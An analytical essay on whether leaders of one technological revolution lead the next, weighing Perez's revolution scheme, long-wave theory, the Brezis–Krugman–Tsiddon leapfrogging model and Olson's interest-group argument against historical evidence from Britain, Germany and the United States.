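# Do the leaders of one technological revolution lead the next?

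## What it means to lead a technological revolution

Technological leadership means being ahead of other countries in a new technology, and it has changed hands several times since the eighteenth century. Britain led the age of steam but lost its lead in the age of steel, while the United States led the age of oil and kept its lead through information technology. These outcomes do not obviously follow one rule, but governments now argue about artificial intelligence (AI) as if they did, and as if the country that gets ahead in AI will dominate the century. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, compares the present race between the United States and China to the 1980s, when American policymakers wrongly feared that Japan would become the leading economic power through its hold on consumer electronics and semiconductors.

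Scholars disagree about what the leaders of a technological revolution led and what their lead consisted of. Both questions have to be settled before asking why leaders keep or lose their place.

### Perez's five revolutions

Carlota Perez (2009), in *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms*, defines a technological revolution as a set of interrelated breakthroughs that form a large constellation of technologies. Two conditions separate it from an ordinary run of inventions. The technologies must depend on one another, and their makers are often each other's main customers, as computer and chip makers are. The technologies must also be able to change the rest of the economy, which happens when firms in old industries adopt the new inputs along with new ways of organising work. In the age of steel, steel was the cheap input, the steamship was the most visible product made from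 it, and shipping lines and transcontinental railways widened the market for other industries. Electric motors, part of the same revolution, let factory owners power each machine separately instead of running them all at once with belts.

Perez counts five technological revolutions and dates each from a single event, which she calls its big bang. The last column of the table gives each revolution's core country, her term for the country where it took shape and from which it spread.

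| Start | Revolution | Starting event | Leading country or countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1771 | Cotton, factories and canals | Arkwright's cotton mill opens at Cromford, England | Britain |
| 1829 | Steam and railways | Test of the *Rocket* locomotive for the Liverpool–Manchester railway | Britain |
| 1875 | Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | Carnegie's steel plant opens in Pittsburgh | United States and Germany, overtaking Britain |
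| 1908 | Oil, cars and mass production | First Ford Model T leaves the Detroit plant | United States, with Germany at first a rival |
| 1971 | Information and telecommunications | Intel announces its microprocessor in California | United States |

The history is less orderly than the dates imply. Three years later, in *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages*, Perez (2012) listed Britain beside the United States and Germany as a core country of the age of steel. She also attributed the shift in dominance from Britain to the United States to an overlap between revolutions. The United States began the next one with the Model T, a decade before the steel revolution had matured in Europe.

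Other scholars count fewer than five revolutions. *Technological Revolutions* (Perez and Murray Leach, 2022) compares their schemes. The economist Robert Gordon counts three, the second of which runs from 1870 to the early 1970s. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT count two "machine ages", one in which machines replaced muscle and the present one, in which they replace mental work. Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, counts four, and AI is central to the fourth. Perez and Murray Leach place AI within the fifth revolution, which began in 1971.

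The number of transitions we can learn from depends on where scholars draw the boundaries between revolutions. Perez starts a new revolution in 1908, when the United States goes from one of two rising leaders to the sole leader. Gordon draws no boundary there and treats steel, electricity and cars as part of one long revolution. Brynjolfsson and McAfee place the whole of Britain's decline within a single machine age, and on their count no transition has finished yet.

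Perez and Murray Leach conclude that the choice of periods is key to any lesson people draw from history for the present, and that it may hide more than it reveals. They add that nobody can judge such schemes correct or incorrect, since each author built one to answer a particular question. They had hoped to pool the data behind the schemes, but found that there was little of it and that economic historians disagreed about it. The warning about lessons seems right, but even if nobody can judge a scheme correct or incorrect, one can still check whether a finding holds under different schemes. A pattern that holds under both Gordon's scheme and Perez's deserves more trust than one that depends on placing a boundary at 1908.

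### Four meanings of leadership

A country can lead in invention, when its people make the discoveries and file the patents, or in output, when its firms dominate the new industries. It can also lead in use, which depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across firms and industries. Diffusion is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the market fills, and its pace varies widely even within one industry. Perez notes that air conditioning, starting in 1954, took 24 years to reach 90 per cent of new American cars, while radial tyres, starting in 1970, took less than eight.

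The last meaning is overall productivity, or how much an economy produces from what it puts in. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour. Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and economists arrive at it as a remainder. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2020), in *British Relative Economic Decline in the Aftermath of German Unification*, splits the gap between two countries' output per worker in this way:

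gap in ln(Y/L) = 0.4 × gap in ln(K/L) + 0.6 × gap in ln(H/L) + gap in ln(A)

Here Y is output, L the number of workers, K capital and H the skill of the workforce. A is total factor productivity, which covers whatever capital and skill do not explain.

Germany on the eve of the First World War shows how far apart the four meanings can lie. Crafts compares it with Britain, the old leader:

| Meaning of leadership | Measure | Germany | Britain |
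|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Share of United States patents held by foreigners, 1913 | 34.0% | 23.3% |
| Output | Share of world manufacturing output, 1913 | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| Use (indirect) | Output per worker in services, 1911 | 73 | 100 |
| Use (indirect) | Output per worker in agriculture, 1911 | 67 | 100 |
| Overall productivity | Output per worker, whole economy, 1911 | 76 | 100 |
| Overall productivity | Total factor productivity, whole economy, 1911 | 75 | 100 |

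Germany had quickly passed Britain on the first two measures. In 1883 Britain's share of those patents was 34.6 per cent and Germany's was 18.7, almost the reverse of 1913. These figures leave out American inventors, so they rank Germany only among foreigners. The output row covers all manufacturing, but Germany's lead was clearest in the new industries. In chemicals it was well ahead of Britain in world market share and patents, and in around 1907 its iron and steel workers produced about 38 per cent more per head than Britain's.

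Outside industry, Germany mostly lagged Britain. More than a third of German workers were still in agriculture in 1913, compared with about one in eight in Britain. Broadberry (2004), in *Explaining Anglo-German productivity differences in services since 1870*, found that Germany had already overtaken Britain in transport and communications, largely because of its railways, but was far behind in distribution and finance. Much of Germany's service sector was spread thinly over a rural country, while many small specialised firms clustered in the City of London. Output per worker is only an indirect sign of how far new methods had spread, since a farm or a shop may be unproductive for other reasons. Still, the figures for agriculture and services make it hard to call Germany the country that had spread the new technologies furthest through its economy.

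In 1910 German output per worker was 24.5 per cent below the British level. Differences in capital and skill explain almost none of this gap, and nearly all of it is due to lower total factor productivity. Crafts suspects that Germany used its labour and capital inefficiently, rather than that its technology was inferior, but leaves the matter open. Overall productivity is therefore a poor measure of technological leadership in the narrow sense, because it also depends on how many people work on small farms.

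The statistics are disputed. The economic historian Albrecht Ritschl used other German output series and found a larger German lead in industry and an even weaker German agriculture. Broadberry thinks so large a lead is hard to reconcile with what is known about industrial incomes at the time. Both estimates put Germany ahead in industry and behind overall, so the example holds whichever is right.

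Even among the new industries the German record was mixed. Grace's Guide's *1913 Automotive Facts and Figures* puts motor vehicle production that year at 23,000 in Germany, 34,000 in Britain, 45,000 in France and about 400,000 in the United States. These are rough totals, but no plausible correction would close the gap with America. N. Stern, in an article of that year translated as German History in Documents and Images' *The Automobile (1913)*, took pride in Germany's record exports and the design of its car bodies, and thought the poor quality of American mass-produced cars "obvious to all". Stern was judging leadership by product quality, but by volume Germany was far behind the United States.

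The United States had been in a similar split position for much longer. Broadberry and Irwin, in *Labor Productivity in Britain and America During the Nineteenth Century*, found that American labour productivity in industry was substantially ahead of Britain's as early as 1840, in the middle of Britain's age of steam. Britain stayed ahead overall because its services were more productive and a smaller share of its workers farmed, and the United States overtook it decisively only in the 1890s. Even in 1911, by Crafts's figures, American total factor productivity was 85 per cent above the British level in manufacturing, 21 per cent below it in services and 6 per cent above it for the economy as a whole. The date when Britain lost its lead could therefore fall anywhere within about half a century, depending on the measure used.

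### Leading sectors and general-purpose technologies

Writers tend to define leadership by what they think matters most in a revolution. One school looks at leading sectors, which are new, fast-growing industries built on recent inventions, such as cotton textiles in the 1780s or cars in the 1920s. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, sums up the view that great powers have become dominant by nearly monopolising innovation in such sectors. On this view, the leader is the country that invents for the new industries and dominates them. American alarm about Japan in the 1980s made sense in these terms.

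The rival school looks at general-purpose technologies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) defined the term in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, with the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor as likely examples. Such a technology is pervasive, meaning that many industries use it as an input, has plenty of room to improve, and makes research in the industries that use it more productive. A better electric motor, for example, lets machine builders invent better machines. Most of the gain therefore arises in the industries that use the technology, so a country with an excellent electrical industry but unelectrified factories would miss most of it. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist whose book Wellisz reviews, builds an account of the rise of great powers on this point. For Ding, the leader is the country that spreads the technology most widely across its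 own economy.

Around 1913 the two schools would have named different countries as the leader. The school that looks for leading sectors would have chosen Germany, which had gained a comparative advantage in chemicals and electrical equipment while Britain's still lay in textiles and its other old exports. The school that looks for the country that had put electricity to work would have chosen the United States. Crafts notes that electricity was much cheaper there, which helped electric motors to spread and transform American factories. Britain led on neither test, though its economy as a whole was still more productive than Germany's.

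### Norms, standards and laws

Leadership is partly about who is ahead and partly about who decides how people may build and use the new technology. Perez observes that each new system of technologies is likely to need new rules and regulations, which in turn shape the technologies. There are several kinds of rules, which people often lump together when they talk about "setting the standard."

A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave, which people uphold by approving and disapproving of one another. Drivers dip their headlights for oncoming traffic partly because other drivers expect it. A technical standard is an agreed specification, usually voluntary, for how to build, measure or test a thing. If car makers settle on a common thread for wheel bolts, that is a technical standard. Nobody compels them to follow it, but a maker who ignores it will have trouble buying bolts. A safety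 standard is a rule or specification meant to limit harm, such as the greatest distance a car may take to stop from a given speed. It may also be voluntary, but it becomes law when a legislature, or a regulator with the power to do so, requires compliance and punishes breaches. A single document can be more than one of these. For example, a legislator who wants safer cars may write a technical standard for testing brakes into a statute.

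The second question is whether the technological leader also has norm-setting power, the ability to write rules or standards that others follow. The answer may depend on whether "leader" means the country that first develops a technology or the one that produces the most of it. German engineers built the first practical cars in the 1880s, and American factories were making most of the world's cars by 1913, but we can't tell from either fact whose car safety standards other countries would adopt.

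## The case that leaders usually lead again

In her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, Perez holds that a technological revolution generally begins in the country that was the core of the previous one. Four transitions separate her five revolutions, and the incumbent kept its place in three of them: Britain from cotton to steam, and the United States from steel to oil and then from oil to information technology. On her account, the only exception since 1771 came in the 1870s, when Britain failed to keep its place in the age of steel. That failure is so famous that it can seem typical.

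The political scientists George Modelski and William Thompson have a much longer list. Their *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996) traces a line of leading economies from tenth-century China to the United States. The list has nineteen Kondratieff waves, surges of growth lasting roughly forty to sixty years that they attribute to clusters of new industries. Each wave starts in a single "lead economy". Thompson's *Revising a Long-term Perspective on Kondratieff Phenomena* (2016) adds that every lead economy has had at least two waves. Britain had four, and the United States may now be on its third.

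People still make this argument about the next revolution. In a version published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), AI drives the next round of American growth and the United States, as the leader in AI, profits heavily from it.

### What a leader carries over

New technologies grow out of old ones, and a country that already has the right people, firms and institutions has a head start. Perez argues that adopting a new technique means combining existing kinds of knowledge, some written down and some learned by engineers on the job. Television, for example, needed makers of receivers and broadcasting equipment, specialised suppliers, repairers, and film and advertising firms that could use it. Economists call such a network of researchers, engineers, suppliers, producers and users a national system of innovation. It also includes the universities that train the engineers.

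Perez, however, is mostly describing what happens within a single revolution, and she notes that a new one often needs new skills. The advantage should carry over best when the new technologies draw on the same science as the old ones. Modelski (2012), in *Kondratieff (K-) Waves in the Modern World System*, gives a likely case. The United States led the last three waves, and he follows Hall and Preston in treating them as parts of one long information revolution based on electricity, from the telegraph and electric power through radio and electronics to computers.

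A leader's old industries also earn profits that can pay for new ones. Thompson (2014), in *K-Waves, Technological Clustering, and Some of Its Implications*, observes that lead economies became a main source, perhaps the main source, of credit for the rest of the world. Large firms and a large home market help after a product is invented. Perez points out that, some time after a product takes off, improvements in production tend to overtake improvements in the product itself, and most of the investment in larger plants goes into these production improvements. A firm with more customers at home should reach that stage sooner. The United States made 32 per cent of the world's manufactures by 1913 and 39.3 per cent by 1928, on the economic historian Paul Bairoch's figures. Its firms also got better at making things through practice, although in some economists' models this learning by doing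 ties a leader to its old methods.

A leader can also attract skilled people from other countries. According to Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership*, about two in three technology workers in Silicon Valley were born abroad, and keeping up this inflow is the most important thing the United States can do to hold its lead. But a lead that depends on immigration can shrink quickly if people stop coming. If the United States and China keep developing at their present rates, Brookings expects the United States to be trying to prove itself China's equal by 2036.

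Modelski and Thompson add great wars to these economic advantages. Thompson (2012), in *Energy, K-Waves, Lead Economies, and Their Interpretation/Implications*, sets out the sequence:

1. A first wave of innovation lifts one economy above its rivals.
2. Its rise unsettles the other powers, and a "global war" of about a generation follows.
3. The lead economy spends its surplus on a navy (in the twentieth century also on air power) and on allies, which makes it likelier to win.
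4. Its rivals and most of its allies come out exhausted, while the lead economy has profited from the war.
5. It leads a second wave and gets a chance to shape the rules of long-distance trade, until other advanced economies catch up.

The United States in the 1940s fits this account well. Its share of world manufacturing had slipped to 31.4 per cent in 1938 but rose to 44.7 per cent by 1953. Mandle (2025) writes in *Modelski's Long Cycle Revisited* that by 1945 it had 61.3 per cent of the world's warship tonnage and was the only industrial power whose industry had survived intact. Britain followed the same pattern more slowly after the Napoleonic wars. It had 66 per cent of the world's warships in 1816, and its share of world manufacturing doubled from 9.5 per cent in 1830 to 19.9 per cent in 1860.

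But war can explain only some of the record. Thompson lists five global wars since 1494, each between two waves led by the same country. None came between the oil and information technology waves, so war can't explain the most recent case in which a leader kept its place.

### How often leaders kept the lead

The leader kept its lead in two of the three transitions between steam, steel, oil and information technology. Perez's scheme puts cotton before steam, which brings the count to three of four. The nineteen waves have eighteen transitions between them, and the lead economy kept its place in eleven.

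Turning a count into an estimate requires an assumption about what was plausible beforehand. The simplest is a uniform prior: before anyone looks at the record, every possible long-run rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If leaders then keep their place in k of n transitions, the probability of a given rate p is proportional to

p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

and the average estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2). For three of four this is 4/6, or about 0.67. The 90 per cent range, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5 per cent of the probability, runs from about 0.34 to 0.92.

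| Way of counting | Kept | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, steel, oil, information technology | 2 of 3 | 0.60 | 0.25–0.90 |
| Perez's five revolutions | 3 of 4 | 0.67 | 0.34–0.92 |
| Robert Gordon's three revolutions | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.14–0.86 |
| Nineteen waves, all transitions | 11 of 18 | 0.60 | 0.42–0.77 |
| Nineteen waves, only where one pair ends and the next begins | 2 of 9 | 0.27 | 0.09–0.51 |

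Under Perez's count of revolutions, the chance that leaders keep their place more than half the time is about 81 per cent, but the range also includes the possibility that they lose it nearly two times in three. The estimate for Gordon's scheme is lower because he treats steel and oil as one revolution, which leaves one fewer transition in which the United States kept its lead.

Even the count of three out of four depends on which country led the age of steel. If Britain still shared the lead, as in Perez's 2012 list, it did not clearly lose it in the 1870s, and the count rises to four out of four. If Germany led, as its lead in chemicals and foreign patents might suggest, the step from steel to oil counts as a loss, and the count falls to two out of four.

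The estimates also need to be compared with each rival's chances. If half a dozen countries could plausibly take the lead and the incumbent kept it one time in three, the incumbent would usually lose but would still be a better bet than any single rival. Much of the argument for incumbents supports only this weaker claim. Skills, capital and a large market are good reasons to think the leader starts ahead of each rival, but they do not show that it will beat all of them together.

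### Nineteen waves in nine pairs

Modelski and Thompson's list of nineteen waves is the largest set of cases, and no other count has more than a handful. But much of its support for repeated leadership comes from how they arranged the waves. Modelski treats it as a "power law" that two waves make up one cycle of world leadership, and the list follows this pattern. Nine of the eleven successes are steps from the first wave of a pair to the second, and the scheme gives both waves of a pair to the same leader.

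The nine other steps go from one pair to the next, and the lead changed hands in seven of them. Britain kept it around 1740, when it moved from Asian and American trade to cotton and iron, and the United States kept it around 1973. The count for China is debatable, because the list treats the Northern and Southern Song as two lead economies although they were one dynasty. If they are counted as one, the leader kept its place in three of the nine steps, which is still a poor record.

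Before the full list appeared, the political scientist Joshua Goldstein (1988) criticised the pairing in *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, asking why a leader should have two long waves rather than one or three. He found no answer in Modelski's work. Modelski said only that the growth period between global wars served as a "mid-course correction". By 1984 Modelski was arguing that scholars should keep the political and economic cycles distinct, yet the pairs are central to the 1996 book.

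The dates also changed. In the early 1980s Modelski called 1913–1946 an upswing and 1946–1973 a downswing, the reverse of what most scholars thought. In the later list, 1914–1945 is a slow start-up phase and 1945–1973 a period of high growth. The later dates are more plausible, but a scheme this flexible is easy to fit to the past.

Rennstich (2002), another political scientist in this tradition, proposes a reason in *The Phoenix Cycle* why the lead survived at just these two steps between pairs. The usual explanation of failure is that success leaves a country with institutions that defend its old industries and hold back new ones. Rennstich argues that when new industries work so differently from the old that they don't threaten them, they can draw on the leader's capital without the usual resistance. Rennstich distinguishes phases of commerce, which depend on networks outside the leader's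 own economy, from phases of industry, which depend on networks inside it. Britain kept its lead as it moved from maritime trade to industry. Rennstich expected the United States to do the same in moving from industry to digital commerce, and so to lead for two long waves.

This rule fits the list well from Genoa onwards. The lead passed from one trading power to the next, from Genoa to Venice, Portugal, the Netherlands and Britain. It moved again when American steel and electricity followed British railways, since both were industrial. However, Rennstich knew nearly all of these outcomes when he framed the rule, and only two successes support it. The rule is also hard to use for prediction, because forecasters have to classify a new technology as commercial or industrial before its effects are clear.

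### Few cases, chosen afterwards

Many of the older waves have little to do with technology like steam or steel. The signs of leadership on the list include the Champagne Fairs for Genoa and public finance for the Southern Song. In a separate table, Thompson credits only Song China, the Netherlands, industrial Britain and the United States with a technological lead. Genoa, Venice and Portugal had at most a European lead in seafaring, and Britain before 1740 led only in trade.

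If we leave out everything before 1740, five waves remain: cotton and iron, railways and steam, steel and electricity, motor vehicles and electronics, and information technology. Leaders kept their place in three of the four transitions between waves. This matches Perez's result, but it isn't independent evidence, because the five waves are nearly the same as her five revolutions.

The four transitions are also not independent. Britain and the United States account for all three successes. The United States kept its lead twice, from steel to oil and from oil to computers. It had the same continental market both times and, on Modelski's account, the same electrical science, so the same causes may explain both successes. The formula behind the 0.67 assumes that the transitions are independent, and if they are not, the range is wider than 0.34 to 0.92. Scholars also chose the eras with hindsight.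 A cluster of inventions counts as a revolution because it transformed a leading economy, so one that failed in a leading economy may be missing from the list.

Many economists doubt that long waves exist, as Thompson admits. Perez and Murray Leach report that most mainstream economists have found long waves an amusing or annoying diversion from standard theory. Simon Kuznets made the classic objection in 1940, responding to Joseph Schumpeter, who had attributed the waves to bursts of innovation. Kuznets agreed that innovation was crucial to growth, but he thought Schumpeter had proved neither that fifty-year cycles existed nor that great innovations came in clusters.

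Thompson was himself a sceptic until he saw wave-like patterns in the historical production data he was working with. He thinks that researchers who fail to find the waves are often looking at total output, when the waves should appear in the output of the leading new industries. He also thinks that the waves were faint at first and became more regular over the centuries. He sees nothing mystical in their length, which he attributes to the time a cluster of new technologies takes to spread and become routine.

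The production data are the best of these replies, but fast growth in the leading sectors is weak evidence that waves exist, because Modelski and Thompson chose those sectors partly for their fast growth. Thompson's last reply matters more for the question of leadership. He would give up the idea of K-waves if economists agreed that new technology arrives unevenly and tends to start in particular places, which is all the argument for an incumbent's advantage requires. Perez doesn't need the waves either, because she broke with Kondratieff and Schumpeter and follows how each revolution spreads instead of looking for swings in output. If long waves are an illusion, the count of eleven of eighteen has to be dropped, but the count of three of four doesn't depend on them.

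### Whether a third wave promises a fourth

Thompson warns that a third American wave does not guarantee a fourth. In the 2012 version of his list, he placed the information wave under the heading "United States II?" and left the industry blank for the following wave, whose start-up phase runs from 2030 to 2050.

The theory's prediction depends on how we group the waves. If information technology is the first wave of a new American pair, the United States should lead the next wave as well. If it is a late addition to the old pair, we can't use the pairing to predict who leads next. Modelski leaned towards the United States. He noted that the country leading each odd-numbered wave had gone on to become the next world leader, and information technology is the nineteenth wave. He called the United States the "favored entrant" for the twentieth, but saw China as a serious rival because of its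 progress in clean energy.

Thompson also worries about energy. He suspects that the next lead economy will be the one that pioneers new energy sources, and that reliance on petroleum could hold America back much as commitment to coal held Britain back. He also considers a future with no single lead economy, in which new technologies start in several places at once.

Mandle's comparison of the United States today with Britain between 1885 and 1914 gives some support to both the optimists and the pessimists. The United States has declined on more measures than Britain had, but it keeps a wider margin over China than Britain kept over Germany. China is gaining on every measure faster than Germany did. Mandle uses the long cycle to frame the comparison and does not claim that it can predict who will lead.

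Even on the favourable estimate that a leader keeps its place two times in three, its chance of doing so three times in a row is only about 30 per cent. Britain is the only country on Thompson's list that has done it, and a fourth American wave would equal Britain's record.

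## The case that success breeds failure

In ordinary times a leading country tends to pull further ahead, because its firms keep getting better at what they already do. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) offers an explanation for why leaders still lose their place. The leader pays high wages because of its skill with the old technology, so its firms see no profit in a new and unfamiliar technology. Firms in a poorer country may find the same technology worth adopting. This explanation doesn't depend on complacent managers or powerful lobbies.

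Other writers had reached a similar conclusion by looking at politics and institutions. They argued that a successful country accumulates old equipment and interest groups that get in the way of the next technology.

### High wages and an unfamiliar technology

The model has two countries, named Britain and the United States, with equal workforces and labour as the only input. A worker produces the same amount of food in either country. In manufacturing, the more a country has already produced with a technology, the more each of its workers makes, though extra experience helps less and less.

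The model depends on the assumption that this experience stays inside the country. Brezis and colleagues defend it by arguing that much practical knowledge is hard to write down and passes mainly between people who meet. They quote the economist Alfred Marshall, who wrote in 1890 that in an industrial district the mysteries of a trade are "as it were in the air". In the model, firms also share the experience, so every British manufacturer benefits from what the others have learned.

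Suppose Britain starts so far ahead that it makes all the manufactures while the United States grows all the food. British workers then earn everything the world spends on manufactures, and American workers earn everything it spends on food. If μ is the share of spending that goes on manufactures, then

British wage ÷ American wage = μ ÷ (1 − μ)

If manufactures take 60 per cent of spending, the British wage is 1.5 times the American one (0.6 ÷ 0.4). Britain gains all the manufacturing experience, so its productivity lead keeps growing. The productivity gains lower the price of manufactures for buyers in both countries, so the wage ratio stays at 1.5 and the United States gets richer without catching up.

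Then a new technology appears. Workers with equal experience of both technologies would produce more with the new one, but nobody has any experience with it yet. A firm deciding whether to adopt it compares the cost per unit under each technology, which is the wage divided by output per worker. Suppose the American wage is 1, the British wage is 1.5, and British workers make 10 units each with the old technology. Each unit made the old way then costs 1.5 ÷ 10, or 0.15, and a firm using the new technology has to produce for less than that.

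| Starting productivity of the new technology | Cost per unit in Britain | Cost per unit in the United States | Who adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.250 | 0.167 | Nobody |
| 7 | 0.214 | 0.143 | United States only |
| 11 | 0.136 | 0.091 | Britain at once, and the United States |

At a starting productivity of 7, British firms sensibly reject the new technology, but American firms can use it to undercut them because American wages are lower. At 6, American wages are not low enough for this to work. At 11, British firms adopt the technology immediately, but American firms can too. Neither country has any experience with it, so the British lead disappears and the wage gap closes. Whichever country then happens to produce more learns faster and pulls ahead. A technology that is clearly better from the start therefore gives the old leader no advantage unless some of its old skills carry over.

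For the follower alone to adopt the new technology, its starting productivity has to fall between two limits:

(1 − μ) ÷ μ × leader's old productivity < starting productivity < leader's old productivity

In the example the limits are 6.7 and 10. If manufactures took 70 per cent of spending, the wage gap would be wider and the lower limit would drop to 4.3. The lower limit rises as the leader improves, so a new technology starting at 7 would attract American firms if it arrived when British productivity was 10, but not if it arrived after British productivity had reached 12.

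The lead changes slowly at first and then suddenly. The next table follows the case that starts at 7 and, for simplicity, holds the mature British technology at 10.

| American productivity | British wage ÷ American wage | American workers in manufacturing | British workers in manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new technology | 1.50 | 0% | 100% |
| 7 | 1.43 | 3% | 100% |
| 9 | 1.11 | 16% | 100% |
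| 12 | 0.83 | 100% | 12% |
| 15 | 0.67 | 100% | 0% |

At first only 3 per cent of American workers move into manufacturing, and every British worker stays there. American firms learn quickly because they are on the steep early part of the learning curve, while British firms are on the flat part. When American productivity passes 10, the pattern reverses, and four-fifths of British workers have to move into farming. By then American real wages have risen about 28 per cent, and British real wages have fallen about 15 per cent because the goods Britain sells have become cheaper relative to food.

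British firms may foresee all this and still not switch. A firm that switched early would bear the high costs of the new technology, while firms across the country would benefit from its experience. Each firm therefore does better to wait for others to learn, so none switches. Brezis and colleagues note that a well-informed government could raise national welfare by paying firms to adopt the new technology early, though they do not pursue the idea.

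### Four conditions

"Of course this need not happen," they write, and they give four conditions for a new technology to let a follower overtake the leader:

1. The gap in wages between the leader and its challengers must be large.
2. Experienced producers must at first find the new technology unproductive compared with the old.
3. Experience with the old technology must not help much with the new one.
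4. The new technology must in the end be substantially more productive.

They use the Dutch Republic as an illustration. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimates that Dutch income per head was about 53 per cent above Britain's in 1700. Holland led in shipping, banking and trade, and its investors were not drawn to cotton spinning. The poorer English took it up, and by 1820 British income per head was higher than Dutch.

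The example fits the model but is weak evidence for it. Brezis and colleagues do not compare the cost of spinning cotton in the two countries, and French occupation and wartime blockades also hurt the Dutch economy before 1820. The model takes its names from Britain and America, but nineteenth-century American industry paid higher wages than British industry, so Germany fits the first condition better as Britain's challenger.

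*Leapfrogging Cycles in International Competition* (Furukawa 2014) varies the assumptions by letting knowledge cross borders and defining the leader as the country that makes the most innovations. When the leader's firms move production to a country with lower wages, people there learn from the new products. This can at most let the follower catch up, because the leader has already learned from the same innovations. To get ahead, the follower must also innovate, and its firms do so only if innovation is profitable enough even when their country lags. If both countries innovate and knowledge spreads efficiently, the lead can pass back and forth indefinitely without any outside breakthrough.

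In Furukawa's model, leapfrogging happens only if new products sell for more than twice what they cost to produce. The estimates of consumer behaviour he cites suggest that such high markups may be possible in some industries, including cars, but not in the average one. If those estimates are right, his model usually predicts that the leader stays ahead.

### Old equipment and old interests

The American economist Thorstein Veblen made an earlier version of the argument in *Imperial Germany and the Industrial Revolution* (1915). He thought Britain was being penalised for having taken the lead. His best-known example was the small coal wagon on British railways, which he mocked as silly and "bobtailed". Larger wagons were cheaper to run, but the tracks, sidings and loading gear were built for small ones. A colliery that bought larger wagons would have had few places to unload them, and nobody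 wanted to rebuild a siding for wagons that were still rare. Germany industrialised later and could borrow British techniques without the old equipment.

Economic historians dispute the example. Van Vleck (1997) argued in *Delivering Coal by Road and Rail in Britain* that small wagons suited the local coal trade because they replaced expensive delivery by road. The railways may have paid more, but customers saved money once the coal left the station. *The efficiency of Britain's silly little bobtailed coal wagons* (1999) disputed this dismissal of Veblen. Veblen's general point holds even if he was wrong about wagons, because parts that work only with one another are hard to replace one at a time. Unlike the 1993 model, that point doesn't depend on wages.

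Pioneers also make mistakes that latecomers can avoid. Odlyzko, in *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*, cites Mark Casson's finding that a better-planned network could have served Britain on the eve of the First World War with 25 to 35 per cent less cost and mileage. Odlyzko traces much of the waste to the 1830s and 1840s, when railway promoters misjudged the demand for travel and few people saw the error. The waste was large for one industry, but it seems unlikely to have lost Britain the lead in steel or electricity by itself.

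The economist Mancur Olson thought that the obstacles were mainly political. In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) he argued that stable societies gather what he called distributional coalitions, groups such as cartels, trade associations and unions that organise to win a larger share of income for their members. Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021) gives the main steps:

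1. The longer a country stays stable within unchanged borders, the more such groups it has.
2. They decide more slowly than their members would alone, because everything needs bargaining.
3. Many of them gain from things as they are, so they delay new technologies and the movement of workers and capital into new industries.
4. Politics turns towards dividing income and away from raising it.

Defeat or revolution can break these groups up. Olson explained the fast growth of West Germany and Japan after 1945 this way, and contrasted it with slow growth in Britain, which had won the war and kept its old organisations. Maddison's figures fit the comparison. Between 1950 and 1979 Japanese income per head rose more than sevenfold and passed the British level. But it was still 27 per cent below the level in the United States, which had also won the war. Olson's theory explains why some countries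 catch up quickly better than it explains who leads the next revolution.

*Explaining the Rain* (Heckelman 2007) reviews more than fifty works that test Olson's theory, from statistical comparisons of countries to narrative histories of single ones. Heckelman reports that Olson's book is the second most cited on economic history, after Alfred Chandler's *The Visible Hand*, but economic historians have given it a mixed reception.

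Part of the difficulty is that countries sometimes defeat their interest groups without a catastrophe. Margaret Thatcher's governments largely did so in Britain in the 1980s. In *Distributional Coalitions, the Industrial Revolution, and the Origins of Economic Growth*, the economic historians Mokyr and Nye (2007) find that Britain also did so in the eighteenth century. Local merchants and small producers then depended on markets that bad roads and old rules protected from competition. From 1699 to 1720, for example, Members of Parliament for Cheshire delayed a scheme to make the river Weaver navigable.

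Parliament eventually overrode such groups. Large landowners and big merchants had learned to profit from a national market, and Parliament approved many private bills for canals and turnpike roads. Even the losers mostly accepted Parliament's right to decide. Mokyr and Nye conclude that shocks of Olson's kind were "neither necessary nor sufficient" for successful change. They agree with Olson that interest groups can block growth, but not that only upheaval removes them.

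The political scientist Robert Gilpin applied similar reasoning to great powers in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). He argued that a country rises partly because its property rights reward productive work, but that those rights also reflect the interests of the groups that held power when the country adopted them. When the old industries run into diminishing returns, these groups have reason to defend the old rules.

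Espen Moe, another political scientist, combined Olson's argument with Joseph Schumpeter's idea that growth comes from new industries displacing old ones. He compared Britain, France, Germany, the United States and Japan in pairs, across five core industries and five periods from the Industrial Revolution onwards. He concluded that the countries that took and kept the lead had enough political cohesion to stop vested interests from blocking change. This version covers success as well as failure, but the explanation becomes circular if a historian judges vested interests weak because the new industry won.

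### Cardwell's law

The British historian of technology Donald Cardwell held that "no nation has been very creative for more than an historically short period" (quoted in Human Progress, *Cardwell’s Cage and How to Break Free*). Mokyr named this Cardwell's law and proposed an explanation. Inventions hurt people who depend on older methods, and Mokyr (1994) argues in *Cardwell Law and the Political-Economy of Technological-Progress* that these people try to use politics to suppress successful innovation.

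In the extracts in SKMurphy's *Joel Mokyr on Creative Forces and Cardwell’s Law* (2012), Mokyr limits the law to societies left on their own. If a ruler in Western Europe let conservative groups suppress a machine, a neighbouring state might adopt it, and the inventor might move there. China, Russia and the Ottoman state were large closed empires with less of this pressure, and Mokyr thinks that is why they could not stay creative. Europe as a whole kept inventing while its technological centre moved between countries, including Italy, southern Germany, the Netherlands, France and England.

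The law can therefore hold within each country even if interest groups do not win everywhere. The committee that awarded the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics to Mokyr, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt credited them partly with explaining how new products kept reaching the market despite the conflicts of interest those products cause.

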